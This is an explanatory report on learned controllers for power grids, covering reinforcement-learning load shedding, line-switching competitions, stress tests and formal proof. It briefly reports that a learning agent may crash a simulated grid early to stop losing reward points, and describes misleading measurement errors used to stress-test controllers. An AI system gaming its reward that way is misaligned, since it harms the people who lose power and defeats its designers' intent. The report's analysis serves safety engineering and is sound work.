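The conventional controller must take over while the grid is still in a state from which that controller can recover, which is a stricter condition than being within limits. Tabas and Zhang's design always meets this condition because its linear rule runs alongside the neural network at all times and can keep the grid in the safe set from any state the filter allows. The handover then requires only setting the neural network's output to zero.

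A separate backup needs more care because a proportional-integral controller acts partly on accumulated error, and that total will be out of date if the controller has been idle. Suppose a learned AGC controller has raised generation by 800 MW to cover a real shortage, and the backup starts from zero. If the plants followed at once, they would withdraw the 800 MW and frequency would fall at 0.17 Hz per second. Designers can avoid this by making the backup track the actual commands while it waits. They also need to delay the return to the learned controller, since two controllers that take turns every few seconds can create an oscillation that neither would cause alone. If one software fault makes thousands of batteries fall back at once, the handovers should be gradual or staggered so that the batteries do not all change output together.

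## Benchmark networks: learned load shedding and line switching

Some learned controllers disconnect customers or switch transmission lines. When one over-reacts, people can lose power at once, without any oscillation or relay in between. Researchers have trained both kinds on benchmark networks, which are standard simulated grids that let teams compare results. The evidence on both comes from these simulations, not from working grids.

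### Voltage that recovers too slowly

After a short circuit, relays isolate the fault within a fraction of a second, and voltage normally recovers straight away. Sometimes it stays low for several seconds, which engineers call fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. This has happened at various US utilities, according to *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Air conditioners are the usual cause. The dip in voltage stalls their motors, which then draw a heavy current, much of it reactive, that holds the voltage down. Disconnecting some of the load lets the voltage recover.

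Researchers commonly use a standard that requires voltage to return to 0.8 of its rated value within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. Conventional relays cut load in fixed steps when the voltage at their own substation falls too low. Because they do not coordinate with other substations, together they may cut more than necessary. A learned controller can use measurements from several substations to choose the load cuts for all of them at once.

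### The price of a disconnection

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a controller with a reward that sets voltage recovery against the amount of load cut:

reward = −c₁ × (voltage shortfall at all buses) − c₂ × (load cut) − c₃ × (invalid actions)

The reward weights were 260 for voltage shortfall, 150 for load and 3 for invalid actions. The shortfall counts only voltages below a threshold, which rises in steps to 0.95. An invalid action is an attempt to cut load where none is left. If any bus is still below 0.95 more than 4 seconds after the fault clears, the reward for that step is −1,000 instead.

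Suppose the reward penalizes load shedding by the fraction of a bus's original load that is cut, with a weight of 150. Cutting 20% at one bus then carries a penalty of 150 × 0.2 = 30. The bus's voltage is 0.02 below the threshold and would recover by itself in half a second, or five decision steps. With a weight of 260 on low voltage, waiting carries a penalty of 260 × 0.02 × 5 = 26, so the controller does better to wait. With a load weight of 75, the penalty for the cut would be only 15, and the controller would disconnect a fifth of the bus's load to avoid half a second of slightly low voltage.

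The 1,000-point penalty also encourages shedding. On the same assumption, another 20% cut raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a single penalised step by more than 3 percentage points. The controller in the study could cut load at three buses, and disconnecting all the load at all three would subtract 450 points from the reward, less than half of one penalty. A large penalty makes sense because voltage that never recovers can end in collapse, but the reward does not discourage voltage that is too high, a typical result of cutting too much load.

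Huang and colleagues, who call tuning the reward a challenge, found a rough range for each weight by trying random actions in the simulator. They then trained controllers with several combinations of weights and kept the one that performed best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller meant to stop cascades, whose reward combines generation cost, lost load and two bonuses for keeping the grid running. It suggests choosing constants that give all four parts a similar order of magnitude. Scaling the parts this way may help training, but it does not show how much an outage matters to the people who lose power.

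### The 2019 study by PNNL and Google

Most of Huang's team worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), while one co-author was at Google Brain and another at Duke University. They used a modified version of the 39-bus New England network, in which air conditioners made up half the load at the three controlled buses. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chose whether to cut 20% of the original load at each of these buses. Training took 1.2 million decisions and 21 hours on one workstation.

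The researchers then tested the controller on 960 scenarios that combined different load levels, fault locations, fault durations and motor characteristics. In the 462 scenarios where voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding, the learned controller earned a higher reward than conventional relays 92% of the time. The researchers also compared it with model predictive control, which simulates the grid's future behavior to search for the best action. The learned controller did better in 57% of the scenarios where that method had the correct motor characteristics.

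The comparison with relays is biased towards the learned controller, because it was trained to maximise the same reward that the researchers used as the score. A higher score also does not necessarily mean that fewer customers lost power, since faster voltage recovery can offset a larger cut. The comparison leaves out the 498 scenarios in which no shedding was necessary and any disconnection would have been an over-reaction. The researchers did check for over-reaction in the paper's second controller, which switches on a large resistor to absorb surplus power after a fault. It never switched the resistor on under normal conditions.

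*AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), an article on PNNL's website, claims that the algorithm could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% and recovery time by an average of 16% in a test environment. The article does not give a baseline for these reductions. The simulated network also has blocks of load rather than individual customers, so somebody must have converted load into customer numbers.

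PNNL presented the algorithm as decision support for operators, who now look up the nearest prepared scenario in a notebook or spreadsheet. But the controller in the study made ten decisions a second, and the voltage standard allows 1.5 seconds for the whole recovery. No operator could review those decisions in time, so the controller would have to act by itself.

### Later versions with safety constraints

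Several of the same researchers later tried to make the controller meet the voltage standard more reliably. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained two controllers on the same faults, one with a safety constraint and one without. After a fault at bus 4, the unconstrained controller left three buses below 0.9 at the half-second deadline and two below 0.95 at the 1.5-second deadline. The constrained controller met the standard at all four monitored buses. It also did better after a fault at bus 7, which neither controller had been trained on.

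"Safe" here means that voltage recovers in time, which a controller can achieve by cutting more load. The training method adds a voltage-safety term to the reward. After each round, the term's weight doubles if any run broke the standard and halves otherwise. After ten consecutive rounds with violations, the weight is 1,024 times larger, but the penalty for disconnecting customers is unchanged. Vu and colleagues discuss how well voltages recovered but not how much load each controller cut. Their safety term includes an upper voltage limit, but it is set at 1.5 times the rated value, far too high to catch ordinary over-shedding.

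The unbounded penalty near the voltage threshold in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* also encourages heavy shedding. For a threshold of 0.95, the penalty at voltage V is proportional to

1 / (V − 0.95)²

At a voltage of 0.96 the penalty is 10,000, and at 1.00 it is 400. This term therefore favours cutting more load even after the voltage has met the standard. The penalty is also 10,000 at 0.94 but only 100 at 0.85, so a serious violation is penalised less than a narrow pass. In a simulation that moves in steps, voltage can jump across the threshold, although the paper argues that it will almost surely never cross because the penalty there is infinite. The threshold itself also jumps from 0.9 to 0.95 at 1.5 seconds, which puts a bus at 0.93 below it with no change in voltage. The ordinary reward still penalises low voltage, so the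 controller may behave better than this term alone suggests.

Other work has focused on adapting to new conditions. The controller in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) receives each voltage's distance from the time-varying standard, which indicates how urgent the shortfall is at each moment. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained policies that adjust quickly to unfamiliar operating conditions. They report that these policies outperformed both earlier learned controllers and model predictive control on a 300-bus network.

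### Learning to Run a Power Network

Switching lines can relieve an overload without disconnecting anyone, but a poor switching choice can overload other lines and start a cascade. Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of competitions in which learned and conventional controllers, known as agents, operate a simulated transmission grid. The 2019 edition used a small 20-line network (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). The 2020 edition was much harder and attracted more than 300 participants (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, 2021).

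The competitions run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. At each step, which represents five minutes, the simulator updates demand and generation, calculates the flow on every line and lets the agent act. An agent can change the output of power plants, which is expensive, or reroute power by changing the grid's layout, which is cheap. To change the layout, it can open or close a line, or split a substation by moving some of its connections from one busbar (a shared conductor) to another. The number of choices makes this difficult. In *RL2Grid*'s example, a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible reconfigurations. Some larger substations have more than 65,000.

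A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends as a blackout as soon as any substation loses some of its demand. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 MW, carry a total of 900 MW to a city. If an agent needlessly opens one, the other two carry 450 MW each. Unless the agent corrects this within a few steps, both disconnect and the city loses power.

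The 2020 agents had to keep the grid running through 24 separate weeks of varying demand, generation and maintenance. In one of the two tracks, an opponent program also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track tested the agents on mixes of renewable and conventional generation that were not used in training. The agents had access to the state of the whole grid and could simulate an action before taking it, but they did not have access to future demand or outages.

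A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks. It reduced the possible actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them, partly by an evolutionary method that makes random changes to the network and keeps the ones that help. The team rewarded the network only for keeping the grid running longer. The organisers describe some of its moves as seemingly superhuman. But on the renewables track, an agent with no machine learning came second, with 49.3 points to Baidu's 51.1. It simulated a fixed list of 200 actions and chose among them.

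The top ten agents on both tracks all simulated actions before taking them. Marot and colleagues conclude that the learning-based teams did not fully trust their own neural networks. The teams also used simple rules, such as doing nothing when no line is close to its limit. That rule works like a deadband and prevents unnecessary switching. The top three agents on the opponent track mostly made a single change and then stopped, although one of them sometimes made up to 15 changes in a row.

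### How often agents still fail

In 2020, every agent failed to complete the same nine weeks on the opponent track, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. On the renewables track, every agent failed to complete the same seven weeks, all with renewables at about 27% or 32% of generation. The 32% share was slightly outside the training range.

Some failures can come from the reward. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if most steps earn a negative reward, an agent may learn to crash the grid early to stop losing points. For example, if an agent loses 2 points per step, it loses 4,032 by surviving a week of 2,016 steps, so it would score higher by causing a blackout on the first day unless the penalty for the blackout outweighed the points saved. Rewarding only the final result avoids this but can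 slow learning, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Many designers therefore also give a reward at each step, often based on how heavily lines are loaded.

*RL2Grid* extends the test from a week to a month and sets 39 tasks on networks of up to 118 substations. It tests standard learning algorithms with and without two rules based on operators' practice. Both rules let the agent act only when some line is loaded above 95% of capacity. Below that threshold, one rule does nothing and the other gradually restores the grid's original layout. The table gives the share of the month that proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm, kept the grid running with 50 switching actions to choose from.

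| Network | No rule | Do nothing below 95% | Restore layout below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest network, the do-nothing rule raised another algorithm's score from 0.07 to 0.86. This is some of the clearest evidence that learned controllers can harm a grid by acting when nothing is wrong, though part of the gain may come from easier training, since the rule also applied while the agents learned. But on the three larger networks, restoring the original layout worked better than doing nothing, and the successful agents tended to reconfigure the grid actively under stress.

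Even with these rules, the best result on the larger networks was 0.29, or about eight days. The researchers used basic versions of the algorithms and limited each computing job to 48 hours, so a specialised agent with more training might last longer. A version with explicit safety constraints did worse than the ordinary one. It struggled even on the smallest network and overloaded lines more severely than unconstrained agents. They suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn.

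Other tasks are too easy to separate good controllers from bad ones. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tested five trained policies on a simulated grid with storage, using three levels of quality for the demand information they received. Under normal variation in demand, all 75 runs lasted the full 3,000 steps, so survival could not show whether better information helped.

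### A learned policy with a simulated check

The contest agents used simulation to choose among actions, whereas *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses it to reject unsafe ones. A learned high-level policy proposes an action, such as opening a line, and a deterministic check simulates the grid one step ahead. If any simulated line loading exceeds 98% of capacity, the check blocks the action and the controller does nothing at that step.

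Malik trained the controller on a 14-bus network in Grid2Op. For the stress test, he forced a line out of service and ran each agent 20 times for up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of simulated operation. The table gives the averages.

| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned agent, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary learned agent with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
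| High-level policy with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check roughly tripled the ordinary agent's survival. The second row contradicts Malik's claim that safety is a hard invariant of the design, because lines still reached 114% of capacity on average. Although the check can block a harmful switch, an outage or rising demand can still overload lines, and doing nothing may be the wrong response to either.

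The perfect result in the third row is probably due mostly to the high-level policy, because the check blocked only one action in every four runs. The stress test did not include that policy without the check, so it cannot separate the two effects.

A one-step check can also miss problems that develop more slowly. Suppose opening a line would raise the busiest remaining line from 85% to 97% of capacity. The check would allow it, but if demand then grew by 4%, that line would reach about 101% instead of the 88% it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. Malik's results under normal conditions suggest that such problems accumulate, since random actions that passed the check kept the grid running for only 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for the ordinary learned agent with no check. He recommends looking several steps ahead in future work.

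The controller was also tested on unfamiliar networks without retraining. On one, it survived an average of 190 out of 200 steps, with a peak loading of 84%. On a larger network, it survived all 200 steps, but so did every other version, including the ordinary agent with no check. Peak loading was also nearly the same for the controller and the ordinary agent, at 87% and 88%. The larger test therefore shows that the controller can run on an unfamiliar grid, but it is little evidence that the controller's design was the reason.

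The paper needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. It has a single author, and some of its details conflict. It gives both 10.0 and 12.4 as the average number of blocked actions for the full controller on the larger network. According to the discussion, ordinary agents failed on that network, but in the results they survived every step. The text also still contains an instruction to insert the figures.

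### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates the flows once every five minutes, after the grid has settled. It does not model frequency deviations, slow voltage recovery or oscillations between generators. A data centre that adds 24 MW in 0.3 seconds looks the same in the simulation as one that takes four minutes. An agent could therefore learn a switching action that produces good final flows but causes a dangerous swing before the grid settles.

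Simulations can include these faster effects. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to adjust how easily power flows along each line, rather than switching lines fully on or off. They applied the swing equation to a simplified British grid of 54 buses and simulated 105 line failures, measuring frequency for 10 seconds after each. The controller reduced frequency fluctuations by about 53% on average. It left most minor disturbances nearly unchanged and made one slightly worse. Limiting the response to minor disturbances matters because the worst failure caused fluctuations about ten million times larger than the mildest. The model holds all voltages constant and covers only one failure at a time, so it cannot show how the controller would perform in a cascade.

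Simulated line protection is simpler than real protection. In *RL2Grid*, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than two steps, so an agent can learn to allow shorter overloads. Real relays have individual settings that a controller may not know, and some could disconnect a line sooner. *RL2Grid* also notes that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to disconnect.

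No human operators take part in these runs. On a real grid, an operator might stop a bad action, but might also respond to the same overload as the agent, so that it is corrected twice. Marot and colleagues expect agents to assist operators rather than run the grid alone, and they planned a later competition around trust between the two. A person has time to review the recommendations of an assistant that suggests a switch every five minutes, but not the actions of a load-shedding controller that acts every tenth of a second.

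The networks are smaller than real transmission grids, and the demand data are realistic but synthetic. The simulator tests only a random sample of failures, so it does not fully test the N-1 rule. It also largely leaves out the wear caused by frequent switching, since engineers disagree about how much switching equipment can tolerate.

Survival rates are also a poor measure of how many people would lose power, because a run ends in the same way whether one small substation loses supply or the whole grid collapses. An agent in Grid2Op cannot deliberately disconnect one district to save the rest, which is the decision a learned load-shedding controller has to make.

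## Stress tests and formal proof before a controller is connected

Benchmark scores mostly measure survival or total reward, averaged over preselected scenarios. But an engineer deciding whether to let a learned controller command real equipment needs to know the largest wrong correction it can make and the conditions that would cause it.

Four measurements help engineers detect over-reaction. Peak response is the largest correction divided by the imbalance, so batteries that deliver 2,500 MW against a shortage of 1,000 MW score 2.5. Overshoot is how far frequency passes its nominal value as it recovers. Settling time is how long frequency takes to return to a narrow band and stay there. Unnecessary load cut is the load a controller disconnects beyond the minimum needed to meet the standard. Engineers can find that minimum by rerunning the event with smaller cuts. It was zero in the 498 scenarios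 that the PNNL and Google comparison left out.

The pass marks below are illustrations for the example grid of the first section. An operator would set its own.

| Test | What it can find | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past disturbances | Responses of the wrong size to realistic events | Peak response of at most 1.2 |
| Search for the worst scenario | Rare combinations that random tests miss | Overshoot of at most 0.1 Hz in the worst case found |
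| Corrupted measurements | Strong reactions to small errors | No load cut, and less than 100 MW of response, while the grid is in balance |
| Delayed measurements | Swings that grow | Swings still shrink at twice the expected delay |
| Unfamiliar network layouts | Dependence on the training network | Settling time at most 1.5 times that on the familiar layout |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays and limits that the simulator left out | Overshoot within 10% of the simulated value |
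| Shadow operation | False alarms on live data | No proposed load cut on a day that needed none |

### Replays and searches

The simplest replay test feeds a recording of grid frequency to the controller and logs its commands. The commands do not change the recording, so the test can reveal corrections of the wrong size but not oscillation. For example, a controller with a gain of 1 and measurements that are one step old would log commands that match the imbalance one step earlier. The log would look nearly ideal, but the controller would oscillate indefinitely once its commands affected the grid.

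A closed-loop replay reconstructs the disturbance instead. Engineers estimate how much power was lost from the rate at which frequency first fell. On the example grid, losing 4,800 MW makes frequency fall by 1 Hz per second, so a fall of 0.1 Hz per second means that 480 MW was lost. They remove 480 MW from the simulated grid and let the controller respond. The simulator calculates how each command changes the frequency. The loss of 1,500 MW of demand in the Eastern Interconnection in July 2024 would be a good event to replay. A battery fleet should start charging after such an event, but not at 3,000 MW, which is twice the demand that was lost.

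Large disturbances are rare, so engineers have few recordings to test with, and many come from grids that had more inertia than the one the controller will join. Engineers also have to keep some recordings out of the training data, because good results on events the controller was trained on are weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

Invented scenarios fill the gaps, but drawing them at random is inefficient. Suppose a controller over-reacts only when the shortage exceeds 900 MW (one scenario in ten), the inertia constant is below 2 seconds (one in twenty) and a measurement arrives late (one in fifty). If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in one scenario in 10,000, and a batch of 1,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of containing no such scenario.

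A guided search does better when failure has warning signs. The search program scores each simulated scenario by its overshoot and then tries variations on the worst ones. For example, a large shortage at normal inertia may produce a slight overshoot, and the program can then lower the inertia and lengthen the delay until the swings grow. The opponent in the 2020 grid competition attacked at random times, so it was a milder test than a program that looks for the most damaging moment. Even a guided search can settle on a moderately bad scenario and miss a much worse one. Engineers also have to restrict the search to events that could really happen, or they will waste time on impossible scenarios.

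### Small errors in the measurements

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, an early study of corrupted measurements by Yize Chen, Daniel Arnold, Yuanyuan Shi and Sean Peisert, tested learned controllers on two kinds of task. In voltage regulation, the controller set the active and reactive power of generators and batteries on a 6-bus network and the 39-bus New England network. In topology control, it switched lines and split substations in the Learning to Run a Power Network simulator. The researchers changed the measurements the controllers received by up to about 5%, but did not change the simulated grid itself.

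The table gives average rewards for voltage regulation over 200 test samples. Rewards further below zero are worse. One learned controller used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the other used advantage actor-critic (A2C). They were compared with a conventional method, model predictive control, which plans with a simplified model of the network.

| Network and controller | No error | Random error | Error chosen to mislead |
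|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, model predictive control | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus, model predictive control | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Both learned controllers beat the conventional one on the small network when their measurements were clean, but they did far worse when the measurements contained errors chosen to mislead them. In one 6-bus case, such errors led a controller to charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a line. Line overloads of this kind lasted more than 8 hours in a 24-hour test. Charging the battery was a real response to a condition that did not exist, which is one of the routes to over-reaction listed in the first section.

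The researchers say that all the controllers showed some robustness to random errors. This overstates the robustness of PPO, whose average on the 6-bus network fell from −0.13 to −3.11. On the larger network, PPO did better with random errors than without, which suggests that chance or poor training accounts for part of the pattern. The averages also varied widely from sample to sample. The contrast between learned and conventional control under misleading errors is large enough to take seriously, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

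In the switching task, misleading errors cut the average reward by 79%, from 202 to 42, and average survival from about 18 steps to 5. This is weaker evidence, because at five minutes a step the controller lasted only an hour and a half even with perfect data, while the competition's better entries ran for days. One printed figure is also impossible, because 200 runs that survive 14 steps on average cannot have a standard deviation of 495. The explanation for the fragility is still useful. The neural network scored its best few actions almost equally, so a small error could change which one ranked first, and in line switching that means a completely different action rather than a slightly different one.

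The paper presents the errors as the work of an attacker, but they can also represent the worst case of ordinary sensor noise or a poor estimate of the grid's state. The researchers therefore want commissioning, the checks engineers make before putting control equipment into service, to include tests of sensitivity to false data. These tests should record both how far performance drops and how long the grid takes to recover after the data improve, because a controller that opens a line and leaves it open is a bigger problem than one that wastes battery charge for a minute.

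Engineers need to test separately for late measurements, by lengthening the delay until the swings no longer shrink. According to the formula in the theory section, a loop with a gain of 0.5 settles when its measurements are two steps old, but not when they are three steps old. A neural network's gain changes with the size of the disturbance, so engineers have to repeat the test with small, medium and large disturbances.

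### New layouts, real devices and a trial without authority

Grid operators take lines out for maintenance and lose others to faults, so a controller will have to work with layouts that were not in its training data. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 layouts with one line missing and 499,500 with two missing. At one second each, a computer can test all the pairs in about six days. Testing the 166 million layouts with three lines missing would take more than five years.

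Testers need to compare a learned controller's results on an unfamiliar layout with those of a conventional controller, or with no control at all, because some layouts, like the larger network in Malik's tests, are so easy that different controllers perform about equally well. The comparison also shows whether the learned controller disconnects customers whom ordinary relays would have left connected.

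A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control device to a simulator that runs at the speed of the actual grid. The device samples its inputs, rounds them, computes a command and sends it through its own communication ports, and each stage takes time. On the example grid, moving from 0.01-second steps without delay to 0.1-second steps with one step of delay reduces the steepest stable response by a factor of 20. A hardware test can reveal such a change even if nobody included it in the software. But if each event lasts a minute, one test bench can run at most 1,440 a day, so engineers use the earlier searches to choose which events to run. A bench with a single device can show what ten thousand copies would do only if the simulator adds the rest.

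The U.S. Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial control. It is not meant for this kind of controller. A language model that advises an operator can fail by inventing a fact, which is a different problem from excessive gain in a battery controller.

In shadow operation, the controller receives live grid data and engineers record its commands without carrying them out. This is the best way to find false alarms, since live data include gaps, stuck sensors and maintenance work that simulated data rarely do. But, as with a replayed recording, the grid never responds to the controller, so a loop that would oscillate in service can look stable. A controller that acts on accumulated error can also appear to over-react, because its unexecuted commands may climb for as long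 as the real imbalance lasts, when in service they would have stopped climbing much sooner.

A few quiet months are also limited evidence that a controller is safe. If a grid averages two major disturbances a year, and they strike at random, a six-month trial has a 37% chance of including none. False alarms are easier to count. If a load-shedding controller proposes no cuts during 30 days that needed none, then at 95% confidence its rate of false cuts could still be as high as three in 30 days, or about 36 a year. A full year without a false cut would lower that limit to three a year.

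### Dalrymple's case for proof

David Dalrymple thinks no amount of such testing is enough for a power grid. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), he argues that AI could make grids more reliable and less wasteful, but that "probably safe" is too low a standard for equipment whose failure can black out a country. When he wrote the essay, he was directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

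He objects first that tests cover a tiny fraction of what can happen. A controller might pass every test of equipment failure in bad weather and still fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. He also distrusts the repairs that follow a failed test. If a controller wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, engineers may add a rule that forbids shutdowns above a certain level of demand, and that rule could later block a shutdown that a real equipment failure requires. Finally, he says that tests show how a system behaved under particular conditions and give no quantitative guarantee of how it will behave under others.

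Tests can support a statistical limit on the chance of failure, so his last point is too strong as it stands, but they need a lot of simulated time. Dalrymple notes that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. To show that at 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 simulated years without a failure. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would take 300 years, or about 110 days on 1,000 computers, which is expensive but conceivable. It would be harder to ensure that the simulated years contain heatwaves, faults and software errors as often, and in the same combinations, as the real future will.

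Dalrymple wants a controller to come with a mathematical proof that someone else can check. Grid experts, with help from AI, would write equations for the physics of the particular grid and for requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum reserve of backup power. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that it meets those requirements under all the conditions that the grid model allows. A separate program, the proof-checker, would verify the proof before the controller could go into service. The checker can be much simpler than the AI that wrote the proof, so engineers need not trust that AI.

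### Bounding the output for every input

Part of such a proof is a limit on the neural network's commands for every input in a region, including untested ones. The basic method finds this limit by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a battery controller reads x, the number of hertz by which frequency is below nominal, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

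h₂ = max(0, x − 0.1)

u = 8,000 × h₁ − 6,000 × h₂

where u is the battery fleet's output in megawatts. An engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 1,600 MW when x is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 Hz. Over that region, h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The largest output comes from the highest h₁ and the lowest h₂:

u ≤ 8,000 × 0.3 − 6,000 × 0 = 2,400

This bound is valid but too loose to be conclusive. The real maximum is 1,200 MW, at x = 0.3. The bound is loose because the calculation combined an h₁ that occurs only at the top of the region with an h₂ that occurs only at the bottom, and no single frequency can produce both.

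Splitting the region tightens the bound. For x between 0.1 and 0.2, the same arithmetic gives at most 8,000 × 0.2 − 0 = 1,600 MW, which is within the limit. For x between 0.2 and 0.3, it gives 2,400 − 600 = 1,800 MW, which exceeds the limit, so the engineer splits that half again and gets bounds of 1,400 and 1,500 MW. The three pieces cover the whole region, so the output never exceeds 1,600 MW there. To allow for a sensor error of 0.01 Hz, the engineer would widen the region to between 0.09 and 0.31 Hz and repeat the calculation. The result would cover every error up to that size, while Chen, Arnold, Shi and Peisert could check only the errors they tried.

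Splitting works well with one input, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces. The size of the network also matters, because each hidden unit of this type is either on or off, and 100 of them have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Most never occur, and good verification programs discard large groups of them at once, but every known exact method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Faster methods compute looser bounds, so they sometimes fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

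### Why a closed loop is harder

A cap on the controller's output would guarantee the 1,600 MW limit without any proof. Formal proof is more useful for properties that no cap can guarantee, such as frequency settling after a disturbance. Such a proof has to cover the feedback loop between the controller and the grid, because each command changes the next measurement.

Ranges behave badly in a loop. Take the simple loop of the theory section, with a gain of 0.8 and a shortage somewhere between 900 and 1,100 MW. Each step really does remove 80% of the imbalance. But if a program bounds the correction and the imbalance separately and then subtracts one range from the other, the bounds spread:

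| Step | True imbalance (MW) | Computed bounds (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 to 1,100 | 900 to 1,100 |
| 1 | 180 to 220 | 20 to 380 |
| 2 | 36 to 44 | −284 to 364 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | −575 to 591 |

By the third step, the imbalance is almost gone, but the program's calculation still allows for a surplus of 575 MW. Better methods track how the correction depends on the imbalance, and they would give the exact answer for this loop. With a large neural network and the nonlinear equations of a real grid, they have to approximate, and the errors build up from step to step.

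A Lyapunov function can be used to prove stability without following the loop over many steps. In this example, the function can be the square of the imbalance. Each step reduces it to 0.04 times its previous value, whatever the starting point, so the imbalance must die away. The proof needs to cover only one step, but it must hold for every state in the region. For ten identical controllers, it must include all ten corrections in that step.

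Finding a Lyapunov function for a realistic grid is difficult. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, concedes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that it may be impractical to prove directly, with explicit formulas, that a grid will remain stable under a neural network's control. She sees promise in neural certificates, where a second neural network learns to serve as the Lyapunov function or something similar. The hard part is finding a candidate function, which is done by training. A small, trusted program then checks the candidate, which should take far less computation. If the check fails, it may find a state in which the function rises, and the next round of training can use that counterexample. Kamal and colleagues used a version of this method for their microgrid.

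### When the grid departs from the model

The obvious objection to Dalrymple is that a grid can behave differently from the equations used in a proof. A proof covers the overheated transformer in his example only if the model includes transformer temperature. Proof also does not remove the danger of a bad repair. If engineers write the rule against shutdowns at high demand into the specification, a proof will guarantee that the controller obeys it even when a shutdown is needed.

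Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only while conditions match the model. He proposes runtime monitoring, in which operators continuously compare the real grid with the assumptions behind the proof. Monitoring works best for conditions that change slowly and that operators can observe in advance. For example, if a proof assumes an inertia constant of at least 3 seconds, an operator who knows which machines are running can see the constant dropping towards 2 during a windy evening and take control away from the learned controller before anything goes wrong.

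Sudden departures are harder to handle. On the example grid, losing 2,000 MW at an inertia constant of 4 seconds and losing 1,000 MW at a constant of 2 seconds both make frequency fall at 0.42 Hz per second. A monitor that reads only frequency therefore cannot distinguish a larger disturbance than expected from an error in the model. If identifying the cause from other data takes half a second, frequency drops by 0.21 Hz in that time, and the backup controller has to take over from there. A proof about the learned controller alone does not cover that handover. Under the stricter standard in Ammann's thesis, a controller, its monitor and its backup would have to be certified as one system.

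The property to be proved should also address over-reaction. Guaranteeing minimum voltages and reserves, which are Dalrymple's examples, would not stop a battery fleet from supplying two and a half times the missing power, just as the barrier filters did not. One form of specification in Ammann's thesis is more relevant because it limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with the controller doing nothing. For learned load shedding, that could mean proving that the controller does not make customers more likely to lose power. The proof would also need a model of the conventional relays, because they would act if the controller did not.

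### What Safeguarded AI has delivered for energy

ARIA originally wanted the programme to demonstrate applications that included energy networks, according to the call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page. It funded an Oxford project called SAGEflex, which ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026 according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. The project dealt with the grid edge, meaning the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that customers own. One central computer cannot direct millions of these devices, so the researchers turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn together. According to the researchers, grid operators and the companies that manage such devices do not adopt this method because it lacks safety guarantees. When the funding began, the University of Oxford (2025) said the project aimed to give operators the confidence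 to adopt it.

The plan was to build a graded set of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing controllers, then extend the platform to ARIA's process of specification, proof and checking. The PSAL Oxford laboratory's own page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs, both from 2026, and presents neither as a formally certified controller.

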